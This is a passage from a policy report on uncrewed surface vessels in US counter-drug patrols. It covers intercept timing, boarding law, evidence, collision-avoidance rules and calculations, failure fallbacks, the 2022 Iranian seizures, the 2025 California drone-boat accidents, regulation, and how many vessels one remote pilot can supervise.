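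No one has had the go-fast in sight since minute 40, and it travels 21 nautical miles in the 51 minutes after that. If it turned 30 degrees just after the Voyager lost it, it would end up 11 nautical miles from the expected meeting point, where the cutter's radar would probably miss it.

The cutter also has to start in the right place, because it is slower than the boat it is trying to catch. If the cutter's speed is *v* and the go-fast's is *u*, the cutter can intercept only from ahead, and only if

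sin *θ* ≤ *v*/*u*

where *θ* is the angle between the go-fast's course and the direction from the go-fast to the cutter. At 20 and 25 knots, the limit is 53 degrees. A cutter 60 nautical miles off to the side would never catch the go-fast, even if the watch floor and headquarters took no time at all.

The table compares other ways of reaching the same go-fast, using assumed speeds. The helicopter takes 15 minutes to launch after the cutter receives the position, and the watch floor sends the interceptor USV at minute 15, as soon as it has identified the boat.

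| Sent after the go-fast | Speed (knots) | Position at first contact | Reaches it at minute | Minutes out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 20 | 60 nautical miles ahead | 91 | 51 |
| Cutter | 20 | 60 nautical miles to the side | Never | No limit |
| Helicopter from the cutter ahead | 120 | 60 nautical miles ahead | 56 | 16 |
| Patrol aircraft already flying | 300 | 100 nautical miles to the side | 45 | 5 |
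| Interceptor USV | 30 | 20 nautical miles ahead | 30 | 0 |
| Interceptor USV | 30 | 10 nautical miles to the side | 104 | 64 |

An aircraft is fast enough to make up for a poor starting position, and its crew can search a wide area if the go-fast has turned. A helicopter crew can also disable the go-fast's engines, but doing so immediately may delay the boarding. At minute 56 the cutter is still 26 nautical miles away. It would take 79 minutes to reach the go-fast if the boat stopped, but 35 minutes if the boat kept heading toward the cutter.

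An interceptor USV ahead of the go-fast arrives ten minutes before the Voyager loses contact, early enough for a proper handover. It then has to follow the boat for about an hour until the cutter arrives. The same interceptor starting only 10 nautical miles to the side would arrive after the cutter. Its speed is therefore most useful when JIATF South already knows which way the smugglers are going.

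### Permission to board

A crew that has caught up with a boat still needs a legal basis for stopping it. On the high seas, a vessel is normally subject only to the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. If the person in charge claims Colombian registry, for example, US officials ask Colombia to confirm it and to consent to a boarding and search. Article 17 of the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking provides for such requests. The United States also has agreements with many states in the region to speed up the process. Under some of them, a few hours without a reply counts as consent.

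A boat with no nationality has no flag state that could consent to a boarding. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship's crew may board a vessel they reasonably suspect of being stateless. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts this rule as customary law. The rule matters a great deal in counter-trafficking because many go-fasts carry neither a flag nor papers.

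The Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act makes it a US federal crime to possess drugs with intent to distribute them aboard a stateless vessel, or aboard a foreign vessel whose flag state consents, even far from US territory. The act treats a boat as stateless if the person in charge claims no nationality when an officer asks, or claims one that the named state denies or does not clearly confirm. A 2022 amendment added boats that show no sign of nationality and have no one aboard who admits to being in charge. Defence lawyers have objected that a state's failure to confirm a claim does not prove the claim false.

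Navy ships can take part because Congress also provided for Coast Guard members with arrest powers to sail on them in drug-interdiction areas. These teams, called Law Enforcement Detachments, board suspect vessels and take people into custody. As GAO notes, they also sail on allied ships, so a Dutch or British frigate can bring an American boarding team to a suspect boat. If no such team or partner force is within reach, a well-tracked boat may get away or, since September 2025, face an airstrike.

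### What a recording could prove

Drugs are usually the most important evidence, and crews try to get rid of them. On 24 February 2026 the crew of a patrol aircraft detected a semi-submersible in the Eastern Pacific and reported its position to the cutter Forward. The semi-submersible's crew ignored repeated orders to stop, but a boarding team got aboard and arrested four people. The vessel flooded and sank, and The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Cutter Forward Interdicts Smugglers’ Go-Fast Boat* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard recovered no narcotics. The cutter's commander said the operation had kept a "potential" 17,600 pounds of cocaine from reaching the United States, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Interdicts Suspected Drug Smugglers in Eastern Pacific Sea* (2026), but the Coast Guard could not weigh the cargo to confirm that figure.

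US prosecutors can still bring a case without drugs. A 2008 law makes it a crime to operate a stateless semi-submersible on an international voyage with intent to avoid detection. The Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act also covers throwing cargo overboard, and it lets courts treat running without lights or fleeing when hailed as evidence of smuggling. A USV's recording could help establish these facts. Its camera might show people dropping bales into the sea, and its radar log could also show the boat was outside any state's territorial waters.

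Such a recording would rarely be enough by itself. In the timing example, the Voyager's record ends 51 minutes before the cutter arrives, so a defence lawyer could argue that the cutter's crew boarded a different boat. Video from a helicopter that follows the suspect until the boarding would answer most of that argument. Neither recording would show who aboard knew about the cargo.

Prosecutors would also have to show that the recording is authentic. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness or a written certificate can establish that a system produces accurate results and that nobody has altered the file. For a Voyager, that witness might have to be a Saildrone employee, since the company runs the vessel. The original file on board would be better evidence than a compressed image sent by satellite. A GPS position is fairly easy to defend, but defense lawyers would likely question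 the error rate of a neural network that labeled a boat a "go-fast".

Prosecutors cannot keep only the parts of a recording that help their case, because US law requires them to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. A recording that showed a second boat nearby, or a long break in the track, could help an innocent crew. But the Navy may be reluctant to release it because it would also reveal the sensors' range.

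Many of these cases never reach an American court. Captain Anne O'Connell of the cutter Stone told WSVN that her crew's detainees had gone to Ecuador or to their country of origin for prosecution. The recording would then have to satisfy another country's rules, so it makes sense to agree on file formats and custody records with partners before the arrest.

### The seizure of 16 October 2025

In one publicised case, a long-dwell USV's contact led to a seizure. JIATF South had already designated the target. According to Williams, the USV detected and tracked it on 16 October 2025 and coordinated with naval forces. A US Navy ship then intercepted the boat, and the Navy valued the cocaine at $81 million. The Navy published this account on 3 June 2026, more than seven months later. In August, Saildrone (2026) identified the USV as one of its Voyagers and said it had "directly enabled" the seizure.

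The Navy did not report the ship's name, the position, the weight of the cocaine or any arrests. The Coast Guard valued the 21,126 pounds from Midgett's patrol at $156.4 million, or about $7,400 a pound. At that price, the October cargo would have weighed about 5 tonnes, but the Navy may have used a different price.

More seriously, Williams does not report when the USV detected the boat, how long it kept contact, or how far away the ship was. The target may have been slow, the ship may have been close, or an aircraft may have helped. Any of these would solve the timing problem, but only some would show that a Voyager can hand over a fast boat without help.

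Accounts also differ on who identified the target. Williams writes that the USV "detected and identified" it, while Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello, 4th Fleet's commander, credits the identification to "our team on the watch floor". The admiral's version is more specific and matches how 4th Fleet has described its operations since 2023. If it is right, the USV found a boat and people decided it was the one JIATF South wanted.

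Sources also disagree about when this work began. Williams says the Navy began using long-dwell USVs in the Central Caribbean and Eastern Pacific in January 2025, while Saildrone says its Voyagers have worked there since 2023. The 4th Fleet's own announcement of Windward Stack supports the earlier date for the Caribbean, and Marine Technology News describes that operation as continuing through 2024. The Navy is probably counting from the start of the first Southern Spear. The seizure came nine months into the work by the Navy's date, or 25 months counting from Windward Stack.

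### The procedures behind the seizure

Sardiello called the seizure the culmination of "months of refining our tactics, techniques, and procedures". Long operations were meant to produce these methods, since a crew can learn to launch a USV in a week but needs months to find out how often the link fails at night or how a busy watch floor handles false alarms. The Navy also chose to place the vessels in 4th Fleet's existing units, so the people who direct ships would learn to use the USVs' reports in their ordinary work. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Plans to Use Unmanned Boats to Counter Drug Smugglers* contrasts this arrangement with Task Force 59, the special unit that tested such vessels in the Persian Gulf.

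Headquarters and cutters would first need an agreed data format for sharing contacts. A useful message includes a track number, the time and position of the last contact, its course and speed, the likely error, and the sensor that produced it. If the time is missing, a cutter's crew may steer for an old position. Two headquarters that don't share track numbers can count one boat twice or confuse two boats that pass close together.

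Handover rules would then specify who keeps watching, who may move the USV, and how long a lost track stays active before everyone returns to other work. After 51 minutes without contact, a 25-knot boat could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,400 square nautical miles. The rules might therefore call for an aircraft after five minutes without contact but require a new cue after an hour.

The published accounts give only the general sequence. Williams and Saildrone describe integration between the vessels and the watch floor but do not give message formats, handover times or the number of tracks lost. Even if the Navy keeps those details secret, it could publish how often handovers succeeded and why others failed.

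In the FLEX exercise off Key West in April 2026, uncrewed aircraft and USVs worked with helicopters and the warship USS Wichita to find and follow a captured drug boat (Archer, 2026). The scenario ended in a law enforcement interdiction and in strikes that destroyed several captured boats. According to DroneXL (2026), the idea is to use long-endurance aerial drones to find the target and fast USVs to close on it.

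This arrangement addresses the weakness in the timing example, because an aerial drone can keep up with a go-fast. But the organisers chose the time, place and target, and Archer does not give distances or mention any failed attempts. The Pentagon's inspector general may provide an independent check. According to the Lead Inspector General, that office has announced an evaluation of how SOUTHCOM, its subordinate commands and its contractors process and distribute surveillance information.

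### Working with Panama

The sequence can be shorter when a coastal state does the boarding. The US embassy and SOUTHCOM arranged with Panama's Ministry of Security for the Corsairs to stay with the National Aeronaval Service after the Panamax exercise. The Corsairs' mission includes protecting Panama's territorial waters, where Panamanian officers can generally stop a suspect boat under their own law. Patrol boats based nearby also have less distance to cover than a cutter in the open Pacific.

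Colonel Ian Fletcher of the Autonomous Warfare Command said the Corsairs can provide information to crews at sea, according to Seapower. A Panamanian patrol boat that receives a Corsair's contacts directly can start moving while the headquarters are still checking the track. The information is also meant to help crews tell routine traffic from boats that need a closer look. The Corsairs complement Panama's forces and its "decision-making authorities", so Panama still decides whether to stop a boat.

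Fletcher also wants to examine how such vessels could operate safely around the Panama Canal. That would be a different task, with large ships in narrow water and far more traffic. The Pentagon's news service, which supplied the article, reports that Panamanian leaders were impressed by the Corsairs but gives no count of contacts, boardings or seizures. The cooperation shows that a partner is willing to try the vessels, but there is no public measure yet of how much they help.

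### Too few ships and boarding teams

Saildrone argues that crewed ships are most valuable for interdiction, so uncrewed vessels should do the watching. This is sensible because a cutter that receives a good track spends less time searching, but it still has to be close enough to intercept the vessel being tracked.

In fiscal year 2023 the Coast Guard supplied half of the cutter support that JIATF South requested, down from 96 per cent two years earlier. GAO attributes the shortfall partly to the transfer of ships and aircraft to intercept migrants. Over the same period, the Coast Guard's drug seizures fell from 218 to 112. Partner nations filled some of the gap, and their share of JIATF South's interdictions rose from 54 to 67 per cent.

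Repair and staffing problems make the shortage worse. *Coast Guard* (MacLeod, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress on 13 January 2026, describes crews taking working parts from one cutter to repair another. They did this 194 times between February 2022 and September 2024, and 145 of those cases involved national security cutters, which mostly do counter-drug work. The service was about 2,600 enlisted members short at the end of fiscal year 2024. Its planned Offshore Patrol Cutters were more than five years late, and their design was still incomplete.

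On 3 February MacLeod (2026), in *Coast Guard*, told another House subcommittee that 1,104 posts for cutter crews and their support staff, about 13 per cent, were vacant in fiscal year 2024, compared with 401 in 2017. She also cited a 2019 finding that, among the specialised units that include boarding teams, one had turned down operations for lack of people while another had handed out flyers to find more work. That finding is old, but it suggests that moving people between units could help before new recruits arrive.

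The timing example optimistically assumed that a cutter was 60 nautical miles away. GAO puts the smuggling zone at 6 million square miles. In the spring of 2026, the Coast Guard kept two cutters at sea, which together would be within 60 nautical miles of about half a per cent of that area. Navy and partner ships add coverage, and commanders place ships where they expect smugglers, but many contacts will still be out of reach.

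Suppose that sensors detect 70 per cent of smuggling boats, the watch floor identifies 80 per cent of those in time, a ship is within reach of 30 per cent, the track is maintained in 70 per cent of cases, and 80 per cent of boardings produce usable evidence. Multiplying these rates shows that the whole sequence succeeds against about 9 per cent of the boats. Raising the detection rate to 90 per cent would increase that figure to 12 per cent, while doubling the share of boats with a ship within reach would increase it to 19 per cent.

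## Navigating safely with no one aboard

A vessel that waits for months on a smuggling route also sits in the path of tankers, ferries and fishing boats. It has to keep clear of them day and night, using the same radar and cameras it uses to look for smugglers. A pilot ashore can help while the satellite link works, but when the link fails, the software has to avoid collisions without help.

### What the collision rules require

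The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, date from a 1972 convention and apply to all vessels on the high seas, including naval ones, with no exception for boats without a crew.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing" and by any other suitable means. Its drafters had human lookouts in mind, and it is unclear how far cameras and microphones can replace them. In *Approaches to Autonomous Ship Regulation*, Von Ah (2025) told Congress on behalf of GAO that Canada's transport department can exempt small autonomous ships from the requirement for a lookout on board. The need for an exemption suggests that a camera does not clearly meet that requirement.

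Other rules cover what two vessels in sight of each other must do when they risk colliding. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one ahead (Rule 13). If two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side (Rule 14). If they cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead of it (Rule 15). The other is the stand-on vessel, which holds its course and speed so that its movements are predictable (Rule 17). It may act if the give-way vessel does nothing, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. When fog keeps two vessels from seeing each other, neither is the stand-on vessel, and each must take care to avoid the other (Rule 19).

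A Voyager at 5 knots is slower than nearly everything around it, so many of the ships that come close are overtaking and have to keep clear. In a crossing, its duties can depend on whether its motor is running, because a vessel with a wing counts as a sailing vessel only while its motor is off. Under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel normally gives way to one under sail, and both give way to a boat whose nets or lines limit its movement. If a Voyager starts its motor while a fishing boat under power, with no gear out, is crossing from starboard, the duty to give way passes from the fishing boat to the Voyager. At night the Voyager's lights should change as well, but the crew of an open boat may not notice.

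### Rules written for human judgement

Rule 8 requires action in ample time and with regard to "good seamanship". Under Rule 2, a crew must also take the precautions that experienced sailors would ordinarily take, and may depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. A program needs numbers, so its designer might define ample time as ten minutes and a safe distance as half a nautical mile. Those settings would suit the open Caribbean, but near the Panama Canal, where ships routinely pass much closer, they would make the vessel turn repeatedly. Rule 8 discourages a series of small turns because other crews find them hard to interpret.

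The encounter rules deal with two vessels at a time, so a third can create conflicting duties. For example, a USV might be required to hold its course for a ship on its port side and give way to another on its starboard side, but it cannot do both. An experienced officer might have slowed down ten minutes earlier, before either rule applied, or called one of the ships by radio. Programmers can write code for the cases they think of, but they cannot list every case in advance.

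Machine learning only partly solves the problem of navigating without a crew. Perry (2025), the chief technology officer of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told Congress that USVs still need more trustworthy sensing and better interpretation of their surroundings, and that AI decision-making is limited in unpredictable conditions where training data are sparse. Fishing fleets at night are probably one such case, since AIS records omit most open boats.

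### From a radar track to a manoeuvre

A basic avoidance program repeats the same few steps several times a minute. It begins by estimating the other boat's position relative to the USV, *r*, and its relative velocity, *v*, which is the other boat's velocity minus the USV's own. If neither changes course or speed, the distance between them after a time *t* is |*r* + *vt*|. Squaring this gives |*r*|² + 2*t*(*r*·*v*) + *t*²|*v*|², which is smallest when

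*t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|²

The program puts this time into |*r* + *vt*| to find the distance at closest approach. If *t* is negative, the boats are already moving apart. If *v* is zero, they have the same speed and direction, so the distance between them stays the same.

When the closest approach is too near and too soon, the program uses the two courses, the bearing and the type of vessel to determine which rule applies. It then tests possible turns and speeds, discards any that would break the rule or create a new danger, and picks one of the rest. After the USV has turned, the program keeps recalculating until the other boat is past and clear, because the other boat may turn too.

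Take a Voyager heading north under motor at 5 knots on a dark night. An open fishing boat without lights is running home towards the west at 12 knots, with its nets aboard. The Voyager's radar first detects it 2.7 nautical miles to the east and 1.3 to the north, a distance of 3 nautical miles. Writing the eastward part first, the relative velocity is (−12, 0) − (0, 5) = (−12, −5), and

*t* = −[(2.7 × −12) + (1.3 × −5)]/(12² + 5²) = 38.9/169 = 0.23 hours

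or about 14 minutes. The distance at that moment would be 0.16 nautical miles, about 300 metres.

The estimate is much less certain than it looks. If the program has the fishing boat's course wrong by 5 degrees, the true distance could be anything from about 700 metres, with the fishing boat crossing ahead of the Voyager, to about 100 metres, with the Voyager crossing ahead of the fishing boat. The program should therefore treat this as a risk of collision. Both boats are under power and the fishing boat is on the Voyager's starboard side, so the Voyager has to give way, even though the fishing crew are breaking the rules by showing no lights.

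Suppose the program needs four minutes to establish the track, choose a manoeuvre and complete it, and its safe distance is half a nautical mile. A 30-degree turn to starboard would keep the Voyager only 0.38 nautical miles from the fishing boat, which is too close. A 60-degree turn would keep them 0.67 nautical miles apart, with the fishing boat passing well ahead. If the new course points into the wind, the wing cannot drive the Voyager and the motor has to.

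| Distance at first detection (nautical miles) | Minutes to closest approach | Distance when the turn takes effect | Closest approach after a 60-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

At a detection range of 1 nautical mile, the turn comes so late that it adds only about 45 metres to the original 300. A low-power radar may well detect a small boat no earlier than that, in which case the quality of the avoidance software's decisions would hardly matter, and making them faster would help more.

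Stopping at minute four would leave more room than turning here, with the fishing boat passing 0.97 nautical miles ahead. However, a stopped boat steers badly and cannot quickly get out of the way if the fishing crew change course. The crew would also find it hard to notice from a distance that a 5-knot boat had stopped, whereas a large turn changes the lights they see.

### How many encounters make a good test

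A useful test of the software would include crossings from both sides, overtaking, head-on meetings and encounters with two boats at once, with some of the other boats breaking the rules. The results should include the detection distance, the closest approach and every human intervention, since a person who steps in just before a collision can make poor software look good.

The number of encounters also matters. If the software handles *n* independent encounters without a failure, its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. A clean record in 300 encounters is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent.

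A failure rate of 1 per cent may be too high for a fleet that stays out for months. If one in 100 of Saildrone's 116,000 contacts from 2023 and 2024 had required the Voyager to manoeuvre, there would have been 1,160 encounters, or about three a week for each vessel. At that failure rate, about 12 manoeuvres would have failed. Engineers would need nearly 3,500 encounters without a failure to show that fewer than one was likely over the same period. They can run that many overnight in a simulator, but simulated fishing crews behave only as the engineers expect, so trials at sea are needed to test the vessel against unexpected behaviour.

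Saildrone publishes totals for miles, days and contacts. Safety would be much easier to assess if the company also published figures for manoeuvres, closest approaches and pilot interventions, most of which should already be in its logs.

### When a link, a position or a sensor fails

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires a ship to enter a planned "fallback state" when it can no longer operate within its limits. Designers should assess the risks of that state and make it possible to test. They may need to provide several fallback states, because stopping, continuing and returning to port are each dangerous in some circumstances.

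| What fails | If the vessel stops | If it continues | If it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | It drifts, and pilots cannot move it | Nobody ashore can correct a bad decision | It enters busier water unsupervised |
| Satellite positioning | It drifts from an uncertain position | The position error grows | It may run aground near the coast |
| Radar | It stays in the path of traffic that it may not detect | It may hit an unlit boat | It makes a long passage with a poor lookout |

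Stopping in the open sea can be unsafe because the water is usually too deep for a small vessel to anchor, so it may drift. A Voyager that stops in the middle of the Windward Passage is about 21.5 nautical miles from Cuba and 9.5 from Cuba's territorial sea. A 1-knot current towards Cuba would carry it across the limit in nine and a half hours. It could hold its position with its motor, but this would use fuel. Other ships would also get little warning that it was drifting. It could look like any other small sailing boat, because the COLREGs exempt vessels under 12 metres long from showing the special lights for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre.

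If only the communications link has failed, the vessel can still detect and avoid other boats. It could reasonably continue its patrol for a set time, perhaps an hour, while it tries a second link, then move to a quiet waiting area agreed in advance. Returning at once is a poor response to a short interruption, because a voyage home of 200 nautical miles would take 40 hours at 5 knots and end in the busiest water of the trip.

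Without satellite positioning, the software can estimate the vessel's position from its compass heading, its speed through the water and the time since the last fix. An unmeasured 1-knot current adds 1 nautical mile of error every hour. Collision avoidance can continue, since radar measures the distance to other boats directly, but the software can no longer reliably keep the vessel outside a territorial sea or away from a reef. Near a coast, the software can check its estimate by comparing radar echoes from the land with its chart.

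A radar failure is more serious at night. Thermal cameras and AIS will still show some traffic, but not every small boat. The vessel should leave the traffic routes and wait for help, unless it is already in quiet water.

Sometimes the radar works but the vessel lacks the power to run it all the time. In the illustrative energy budget for a vessel whose generator has failed, the radar could run for a third of the time. How the software divides up that time greatly affects how much warning the vessel gets. An open boat heading straight for the Voyager at 25 knots closes a gap of 3 nautical miles in six minutes. If the radar runs for one minute in every three, the Voyager still has at least four minutes' warning. If it runs for 20 minutes and then rests for 40, the boat can arrive and leave unnoticed. Some radars, however, take a minute or more to warm up, which makes short cycles impractical.

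### Interference and tampering

Deliberate interference with satellite navigation can resemble an ordinary breakdown. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal with noise, while spoofing transmits a false signal that leads the receiver to a wrong position. Spoofing is more dangerous because losing the signal triggers a fallback, but a false position may not. The usual defence is to compare independent measurements. If the satellite position jumps by 2 nautical miles while the compass, speed log and radar image of the coast show no such movement, the software should stop using the satellite position and alert the pilots.

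A false command could do more harm than a false position. Perry lists cybersecurity among the unsolved problems of USVs because they may depend on vulnerable networks. The IMO's code requires ships to accept data only from authorised and authenticated sources, and bars two control stations from controlling a ship at the same time. The response to a lost link also needs thought, because if every interruption sends a vessel home, a smuggler who can interrupt the link can make the vessel leave its station.

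Physical tampering is harder to prevent because anyone with a boat can reach a slow, uncrewed vessel. Its owner can encrypt the data, store as little as possible and fit alarms that report a boarding. These measures protect the data but do not stop anyone from towing the vessel away.

### Iran's seizures in 2022

On 29 August 2022, a support ship of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy seized a Saildrone Explorer in the Persian Gulf and released it four hours later, according to The Iran Primer. On 1 September, the Iranian navy's frigate Jamaran lifted two more Explorers from the Red Sea and kept them for 18 hours. The Explorer is built to stay at sea for long periods, so these cases are directly relevant to counter-trafficking patrols, although no similar seizure by smugglers is on record.

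The two sides gave different accounts of the Red Sea seizure. Iranian media reported that the Jamaran had repeatedly found the vessels in shipping lanes and warned their operators that they were a hazard (Janes, 2022). NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) places their patrol area at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane. The distance matters because COLREGs Rule 10 requires vessels not using a traffic separation scheme to stay well away from it. But a boat making 2 knots covers four nautical miles in two hours, so even an accurate description of the patrol area does not show where the vessels were at every moment, though their position logs could.

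The Explorers came back without their cameras. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that it was unclear whether the Iranians had removed them or they had come loose when the crew hauled the vessels aboard. The Navy had said after the August incident that the Explorer's equipment was commercially available and stored no sensitive or classified information (Marine Technology News, *Iran Caught Trying to Capture US Navy Sea Drone*). If so, the intelligence loss was small. A Voyager that records suspected smugglers' movements, or shows how far away it can detect them, could reveal more.

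In all three cases, US forces recovered the vessels within a day. US warships were close enough to intervene in the Red Sea, but a Voyager in the Eastern Pacific may be hundreds of miles from the nearest US warship.

### The California accidents in 2025

The two best-documented accidents of summer 2025 involved small, fast boats. During a Navy test off California in July, a software fault left one drone boat idling. While officials tried to fix it, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other, according to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed.

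Some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. The failures included poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause suggests that officials had concerns about the software, but it does not show that L3Harris caused either accident.

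The closest-approach formula should work for a stationary boat. The explanation given to Reuters suggests the problem was in the connection between the navigation program and the machinery it controls. A correct stop command has no effect if it never reaches the engine, and an engine still running on an old command can kill someone holding a towline. Engineers need to test that connection as carefully as the avoidance rules, including what the engine does when messages stop arriving.

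These were not long-dwell vessels. BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, is 16 feet long and has a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). At that speed it can run for about 32 hours and covers 100 metres in 9 seconds. A Voyager at 5 knots takes 39 seconds, which gives a pilot far more time to correct a mistake. The accidents are therefore more relevant to interceptor USVs than to Voyagers, although any uncrewed vessel can suffer the same kind of software fault.

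The Navy kept using both companies' boats. On 17 July 2026 it included BlackSea's craft in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii for the first time, shortly after US forces had used Saronic's Corsairs in combat. This shows confidence in the boats, but neither operation tested whether they could operate safely among fishing vessels.

### Who approves an uncrewed vessel

In US waters, the Coast Guard applies the same regulations to commercial autonomous ships as to any other ships. A company that wants to test or operate one normally asks the Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for the area, who decides case by case. Von Ah told Congress in December 2025 that these officers had received 48 such requests since 2024. Companies had complained that their treatment might vary from port to port, and Coast Guard headquarters was working on common guidance for assessing risk.

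The Coast Guard can accept new technology that proves as safe as the old, but it has little power to reduce crew requirements. Several statutes set minimum crews or assume that people are on board. Officials said they could waive these requirements only under a pilot programme for recovering rockets at sea. They also said they had seen too few examples to judge the technology, partly because companies kept their designs secret and partly because the crewing laws discouraged trials.

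Canada has a more specific policy for uncrewed craft up to 12 metres long or 15 gross tons. Such a vessel must broadcast a signal that identifies it as autonomous, its operator must tell the Canadian Coast Guard in advance, and a qualified person must always be at the controls ashore or ready to take over. The 10-metre Voyager would meet the length limit. The United Kingdom changed its rules in December 2023 to allow remote operation of small commercial vessels under 24 metres. Both countries started with small craft, which are less likely to sink a ship in a collision, although a 10-metre vessel could still kill people in an open boat.

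Private classification societies provide another check by inspecting a vessel's design and construction against their own technical rules. Insurers and governments often rely on the resulting certificates. In 2023 one such society, ABS, gave the Voyager the first class certificate for a commercial uncrewed surface vehicle, according to Naval Today's *Saildrone deploys 20 USVs to support US Navy's activities along southern border*. The certificate is independent evidence that the vessel met a recognised standard, but it does not show how often the software avoids an unlit boat.

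The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), though the IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 1 July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

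The code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries, and ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. The Explorers that Iran seized were US government property, so the exclusion would have covered them. It is less clear whether it covers the Voyagers in the Caribbean, because Saildrone owns and operates them while the Navy pays for the service. The question matters little for now, since a 33-foot surveillance boat is far too small for the code and carries no cargo. It could matter more if governments extend binding rules to small craft. The COLREGs apply to the Voyagers in any case.

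The Navy could write parts of the code into its contracts. The code calls for one human master, who may be ashore, to be responsible for a ship at any given time, and for an override that is simple to use and independent of the system it controls. It also calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days. A long-dwell vessel would need to keep them longer. If a Voyager on a 100-day deployment kept only 30 days of records on board, it would have overwritten its records of any collision in the first 70 days by the time it reached port.

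## Supervising the vessels over long deployments

A Voyager on a 180-day deployment needs supervision for 4,320 hours, and no one person supervises it for more than a few hours at a time. The contractor's pilots keep the vessel safe and on course. Analysts review the contacts its sensors detect, and naval officers decide where it should go and what to do about a suspect boat. The Navy has confirmed the officers' role in 4th Fleet's operations and, in outline, the analysts' role. The evidence about the pilots' role comes mostly from Saildrone's descriptions of its work worldwide.

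### Pilots, analysts and officers

Saildrone's *USV Pilot* (2026), a job advertisement, asks for mariners with at least five years of command experience. They would work eight-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, planning passages, keeping a reasonable distance from other ships, and reporting serious faults to colleagues. Mission controllers rank above them, overseeing daily operations and dealing with customers, according to another Saildrone job listing. Neither listing mentions the Caribbean or says how many vessels each pilot handles. Such pilots very likely supervise 4th Fleet's Voyagers, however, because Saildrone operates those vessels under contract and, as MarineLink reports, people pilot the same model around the clock on the Great Lakes.

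The "pilot" of one of these vessels rarely operates the controls by hand. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes "direct" control of a vessel's functions from "tactical" control, which influences one vessel's decisions in the short term. Setting a Voyager's waypoints is closer to tactical control. According to Saildrone's *Behind the Scenes*, an older account of science missions, staff gave some vessels new tasks several times a day and left others alone for a week, but monitored all of them day and night.

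The analysts' work looked unmanageable at first. In January 2024, Rear Admiral James Aiken, then commander of 4th Fleet, said his operators had to comb through about 2 terabytes of data by hand in an average week. He called it "overwhelming" and wanted AI tools to find what mattered (DefenseScoop, *Navy’s 4th Fleet sets sights on command center upgrades for drone ops*). Saildrone's totals for 2023 and 2024 average about 36 contacts without AIS per vessel per day. If 20 Voyagers at sea each found that many, and an analyst spent three minutes on each contact, the review would take 36 hours of work a day.

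JIATF South designated the target in the October 2025 seizure, and 4th Fleet's commander credited his watch-floor team with identifying it, as Williams reports. Under the 2025 contract, however, Saildrone was to send its data directly to JIATF South's watch floor. Both headquarters may therefore look at the same contact, and neither the Navy nor the company explains which one makes the final decision.

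The Navy's long-term plan gives sailors a larger role. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told senators in April 2026 that USVs "require trained professional sailors", organised in USV squadrons. At the same hearing, Rebecca Gassler, who buys uncrewed systems for the Navy, described three recent contracts under which companies operate vessels. The government owns the vessels in two of them. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), recent awards supported both 4th Fleet and a campaign in the Middle East, but Gassler did not say which contract served which.

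### How many vessels one person can mind

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, named after the way one person's attention spreads over several robots:

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a vessel can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *IT*, the interaction time, is how long a person needs to restore that performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The number of interactions that fit into one neglect time is the number of other robots the person can attend to before the first needs help again, and the "plus one" is the first robot.

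The table applies the formula to a pilot ashore. The middle row comes from the "six-ships concept", in which one person inspects each ship for about ten minutes every hour in quiet open water. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes it but warns that even one uncrewed ship is hard to monitor effectively with current displays. The other two rows are illustrative.

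| Conditions | *NT* (minutes) | *IT* (minutes) | Fan-out | Vessels if the pilot is busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, open water | 57 | 3 | 20 | 14 |
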